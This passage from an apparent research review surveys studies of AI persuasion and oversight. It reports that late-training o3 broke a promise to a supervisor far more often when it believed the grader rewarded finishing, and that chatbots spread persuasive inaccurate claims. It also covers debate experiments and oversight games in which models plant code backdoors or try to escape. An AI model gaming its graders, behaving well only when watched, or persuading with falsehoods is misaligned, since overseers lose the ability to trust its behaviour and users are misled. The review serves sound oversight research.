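On average across 14 coding tests, later versions of o3 sided with the grader more than earlier ones. The results changed much less across versions when the documents set two other parties against each other, such as users and OpenAI's leadership. Only two of the four main tests showed a clear rise, and the other two gave mixed results.

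A test of honesty produced a larger change. The model had to promise a supervisor that it would not use a certain file-editing tool, and then faced a task it could complete only by using the tool.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards finishing the task | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
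| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version was more honest than the early one when it believed the grader wanted honesty, so it would have scored better on a test that made the grader's wishes obvious. But its honesty depended much more on those wishes, so good behaviour under observation is weaker evidence of good behaviour elsewhere.

On another set of tests, designed to tempt models to look for the grader, the early and late versions behaved similarly. They mentioned the grader in 30–32% of transcripts and aimed their final action at it in 39–42%. An overseer who relied on those two measures would have seen little change over the run.

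Højmark and colleagues did not measure how convincing people found the model's answers, and a single run without safety training is weak evidence about finished products. Still, the result makes one cause of rising persuasiveness more plausible. A model that follows its grader's preferences will get better at producing whatever the grader rewards, including answers that only look right.

### When persuasiveness helps the judge

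More persuasive models do not always make errors harder to find. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) used the same kind of hidden-story test as Michael and colleagues, but with AI models as the debaters. In the comparison condition, called consultancy, the judge questions a single adviser who defends either the right or the wrong answer. Software marked each quotation as verified if it matched the story word for word.

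To make a model more persuasive, the experimenters had it write up to 16 versions of each argument, and a second model picked the one most likely to persuade the judge. The second model had not read the story, so it selected for persuasiveness without checking whether the arguments were true.

The judge became more accurate when debaters were more persuasive, but less accurate when lone advisers were. Extra skill helped the debater with the right answer more than its opponent, probably because genuine quotations supporting the truth were easier to find. When a lone adviser defended a false answer, nobody pointed out what it had left out. If lone advisers always persuaded the judge, the judge would be right half the time, because half of them defend the wrong answer.

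With the most persuasive models, human judges were right 88% of the time after debates and 78% after consultancy, compared with 60% without help. Model judges scored 76%, 54% and 48%, respectively. The trend in accuracy as persuasiveness increases, however, was measured with model judges.

These debates had an advantage over many real disputes because the decisive evidence was in a short text and software could confirm the quotations. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* notes that earlier experiments with mathematics, code and logic found smaller gains from debate over consultancy.

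In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested debates without a hidden text. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued about little-known developments in science and technology, such as the history of supersonic aircraft. The experimenters chose judges so that about half began with a false general belief about the topic. Debate raised human judges' accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while consultancy made no significant difference.

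Despite this real improvement, people still chose the wrong answer 42% of the time. Results for model judges were mixed. GPT-5.2 improved from 85% to 90%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85% to 79%, though the fall was not statistically significant. When panels of similar model judges discussed a debate among themselves, judges in the minority abandoned a right answer more often than a wrong one. Asking several similar judges to agree could therefore remove one judge's correct objection.

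### Persuasive chatbots and accurate claims

Most research on AI persuasion concerns political opinions. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest experiments. Nearly 77,000 people in the UK talked to one of 19 models about a political issue and rated their agreement with a statement before and after. A model with web search then checked 466,769 of the chatbots' factual claims, and its ratings were close to those of professional fact-checkers.

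Overall, 81% of the claims were mostly accurate, but several changes that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o moved opinions 3.5 percentage points further than the August 2024 version, but its share of accurate claims was 12.5 points lower. Telling the newer version to fill its arguments with facts and evidence made it even more persuasive but lowered its share of accurate claims from 78% to 62%.

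The combination of methods that the researchers estimated to be most persuasive produced about 22 claims per conversation, of which 30% were inaccurate, or about 6.6 false claims. The average conversation had 5.6 claims, of which 16% were inaccurate, or about 0.9 false claims. The error rate nearly doubled, but the number of errors rose about sevenfold because the model also made many more claims.

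Models can become more persuasive without becoming less accurate. Larger models were both more persuasive and more accurate than smaller ones given the same conversational training. Training models to imitate successful conversations raised accuracy by about five points without making them more persuasive. Telling models to make up information increased the share of false claims but did not make them more persuasive either. False claims therefore look more like a side effect of producing many claims quickly than the reason people change their minds.

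*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports later experiments that compared AI with skilled human persuaders, using 18,978 conversations. AI moved opinions 4.6 points further than elite competitive debaters did, even though the debaters had prepared and could win large cash prizes. Limiting the AI to messages of human length, sent at human speed, removed its advantage over debaters who had since had extra coaching. These limits also cut the number of checkable claims per conversation from about 37 to 12.

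The more worrying result for overseers is that people were bad at noticing false claims. How strongly they felt that their partner had lied or made things up was almost unrelated to the share of the partner's claims that were inaccurate (a correlation of 0.05). Inaccurate claims were also about as strongly associated with persuasion as accurate ones. Without outside help, these listeners would have discovered very few errors.

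When the researchers contacted people again five to ten months later, the AI's persuasive effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9. Some convincing errors may therefore lose their influence without anyone exposing them, and the stock model could include this as a second way for errors to leave the stock. This fading helps less when someone has already acted on the answer, or when a false result remains in a document or program that people still use.

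*Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) reports far fewer inaccuracies than were found in the 2025 experiments. In its experiment, telling people that a chatbot was trying to persuade them made it less persuasive. An automated check rated 95.7% of the chatbot's 12,681 claims as accurate, but a quarter of the 1,448 conversations contained at least one claim that failed. About half of the failures were borderline. The models, issues and fact-checking methods differed from those in the 2025 experiments, so the higher accuracy rate does not show that persuasive AI in general has become more accurate.

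These studies also don't measure the false acceptance rate. Someone can change their mind about a tax policy without believing every claim in the argument, and many political questions have no ground truth. Jones and colleagues came closer to measuring it by using questions with right answers. In an experiment with feedback after every answer, AI advisers persuaded participants 83% of the time and human advisers 65%. In the first experiment, participants answered 51% of the final questions correctly before talking to the AI and 47% afterwards.

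### Oversight across a capability gap

If models keep improving, the systems that check them will too. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) studies whether the models or their overseers gain more. In its experiments, language models play four games in which an overseer, the Guard, tries to stop a deceiver, Houdini.

Each model received a separate Elo rating for each role. Elo ratings come from chess and predict the result of a match from the difference between two players. If the Guard's rating is E_G and Houdini's is E_H, the Guard's chance of winning is

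1 / (1 + 10^((E_H − E_G)/400)).

The experimenters then plotted these ratings against general ability, as measured by Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two chatbots' answers. The slope of each role's line shows how much a more capable model gains in that role. For this comparison, they set the gap in general ability at 400 points, at which the stronger model would win about 10 of every 11 votes.

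They also allowed oversight in stages, with a trusted model checking a slightly stronger one, which then checks a stronger one still. Every stage has to succeed, so two stages with a 60% chance each would both succeed only 36% of the time. The last column gives the success rate with the best number of stages.

| Game | The Guard's task | Role that gains more from general ability | Guard's success at a 400-point gap |
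|---|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Villagers identify the killer among them | Guard | 13.5% |
| Debate | Pick the true side | Guard | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | Spot a hidden flaw in a program | Houdini | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping in a role-play | Guard | 9.4% |

At this gap, debate's success rate was much higher than the others, but only slightly above the 50% a judge would achieve by guessing.

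The slopes are more encouraging. In three of the four games, the Guard gained more from general ability than Houdini did. If both sides improved equally and the trends stayed linear, the Guard's chances would rise in those games. Overseers would fall behind if the gap in ability widened, for instance if a developer trained a much stronger model before it had a trustworthy checker of similar strength.

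In Backdoor Code, by contrast, more capable models won more often as Houdini because more of their hidden flaws worked. The flaws that did work were no harder to detect than working flaws written by less capable models.

The games are simple, and the models were deceptive because they were instructed to be. Many of the hidden flaws would have been obvious to a person. Engels and colleagues present their percentages as a first step towards measuring oversight, and the differences between games are more informative than any single number.

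### Changes over time and comparisons at one moment

Few of these results track changes over time. Wen and colleagues compared models before and after training, and Højmark's team followed one model through four stages of a run. The 2025 persuasion experiments compared two releases of GPT-4o seven months apart, and the 2026 experiments followed the same people for several months. The debate experiments and the four oversight games compared models or methods available at about the same time.

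Comparing weaker and stronger models at one moment is a risky way to predict what later models will do, because developers also change how they train models, and those changes can have large effects. The two versions of GPT-4o were probably about the same size, yet they differed in persuasiveness by more than the gain Hackenburg and colleagues predicted from a hundredfold increase in computing power.

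The largest gap in the evidence is the discovery rate. In these experiments, evaluators gave a verdict within minutes or at the end of a conversation, and nobody recorded how long an accepted error went undiscovered. In the First Proof case, the answer to problem 2 was exposed as wrong six days after it was accepted, but one error isn't enough to estimate a rate. We therefore can't tell from this evidence whether the number of undiscovered errors is growing.

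An overseer could test whether error discovery keeps pace with persuasiveness by giving each new model a fresh set of equally difficult questions with known answers and having evaluators judge the results under the same conditions. The overseer would then put the wrong answers that evaluators accepted through a copy of the normal review process, where nobody can act on them, and count how many are discovered each week. This would measure each model's error rate, false acceptance rate and discovery rate.

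Detecting a change in the false acceptance rate requires more answers as models improve. By the usual statistical standards, detecting a rise from 50% to 60% takes about 390 wrong answers from each model. Collecting them takes about 780 answers from a model that is wrong half the time, but about 7,800 from one that is wrong 5% of the time. Harder questions would produce errors faster, but the result would then apply only to hard questions.

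### Where discovery is getting cheaper

There is little direct evidence on how the effort needed to find errors has changed, but it is most likely to fall where software can do the checking. Computer-checked proofs are the clearest case, especially now that AI can write the Lean code, although someone still has to compare the theorem in the code with the intended one.

Programs with good tests and quotations from a known text are similar, but these checks cover less than they seem to. In Wen's programming task, faulty programs passed all the tests that evaluators had time to write. A genuine quotation can also be misleading out of context.

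Cheaper AI models can help check ordinary mathematical prose, but they miss some of the same errors, which limits what repeated checks can find. Checking answers that need expert judgement takes experts' time, and AI produces answers much faster than new experts can be trained.

Jones and colleagues list kinds of advice where easier checking would help even less. The results of financial, dietary or career advice may take years to appear. When someone follows an AI's advice and fails to get a job, the advice may not have been the reason. Many historical and personal questions never get a definite answer. For these tasks the discovery rate may be close to zero, and the number of undiscovered convincing errors could grow for as long as people keep asking.

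Cheaper checks also do not guarantee a higher discovery rate. Suppose people rely on 10,000 accepted answers, and a team checks 1,000 of them at random each week. If checking a wrong answer reveals the error 80% of the time, the weekly discovery rate is 8%. If the cost of a check then halves, the same budget pays for 2,000 checks a week, but if people by then rely on 40,000 answers, the discovery rate falls to 4%. The cost of a check would have to fall by three-quarters to keep the rate at 8%, and by more if the newer errors are also harder to catch.
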